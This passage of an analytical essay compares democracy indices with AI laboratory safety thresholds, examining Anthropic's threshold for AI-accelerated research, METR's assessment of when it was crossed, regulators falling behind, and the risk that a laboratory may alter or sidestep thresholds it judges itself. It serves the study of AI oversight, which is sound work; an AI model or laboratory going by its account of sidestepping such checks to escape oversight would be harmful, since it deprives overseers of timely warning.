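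Some of METR's evidence supports Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Most of the individual gain did not carry over into faster model improvement. METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, where the three researchers expect AI to do best.

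The slowness of institutions is less reassuring if those meant to oversee AI are slow too. Kulveit and colleagues expect regulators to fall behind, and firms that adopt AI cautiously to lose out to less cautious competitors. Change could well be fast inside AI laboratories but slow in ministries, schools and courts. Laboratories would then need monthly figures on permissions, incidents and oversight, while a yearly index would be enough for the rest of society.

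### Thresholds that act on expected change

Democracy indices show backsliding only after scores fall. By contrast, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

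Such a threshold can make the delay negative, meaning that the warning comes before the event. In the fast case above, monthly reports give a verdict after five months, when people have lost 0.15. A rule that projected the latest trend three months ahead would predict a fall of 0.12 from the first month's data and issue a warning after two months, when people have lost 0.06. But a single noisy reading of 0.03 would trigger the same warning, so the rule would produce many more false alarms.

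Anthropic's announcement was not early in this sense. METR thinks the company's models may already have crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July, 118 days before the announcement. The announcement also came five days after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had concluded from that assessment that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. By basing the announcement on expectation, Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without settling whether its current models had reached it. That may have been a way to avoid an awkward admission, but it was also a sensible way to handle an estimate with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, since waiting for the whole range to rise above 2 could take a long time.

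Experts can expect too much change or too little. Bright Line Watch's political scientists have tended to predict more decline than occurred. On AI, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so a threshold based on its forecasts would have been triggered late.

A more serious weakness is that Anthropic makes the forecast, judges whether it meets the threshold and can change the threshold. It changed its threshold for automated research between the February and August reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects laboratories to alter or sidestep thresholds when crossing them seems harmless. V-Dem has changed its rule too, but it publishes its scores and code, so anyone can apply the old rule to the new data. Only Anthropic and METR can apply Anthropic's old threshold to the redacted evidence.

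An expectation threshold would be more credible if the company published a probability and a date, such as a 60 per cent chance that its research will be twice as fast by March. An evaluator with access to the private data could say whether it agreed, and readers could later compare the forecast with what happened, as they can with V-Dem's Watchlist.

The response should also depend on how likely the forecast is to be right. Monthly reporting and wider access for evaluators disrupt little if the alarm is false, so even a modest probability that it is right would justify them. Stopping a training run is far more disruptive, and METR's judgement that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk suggests that crossing this threshold would not have been enough to justify a stop.
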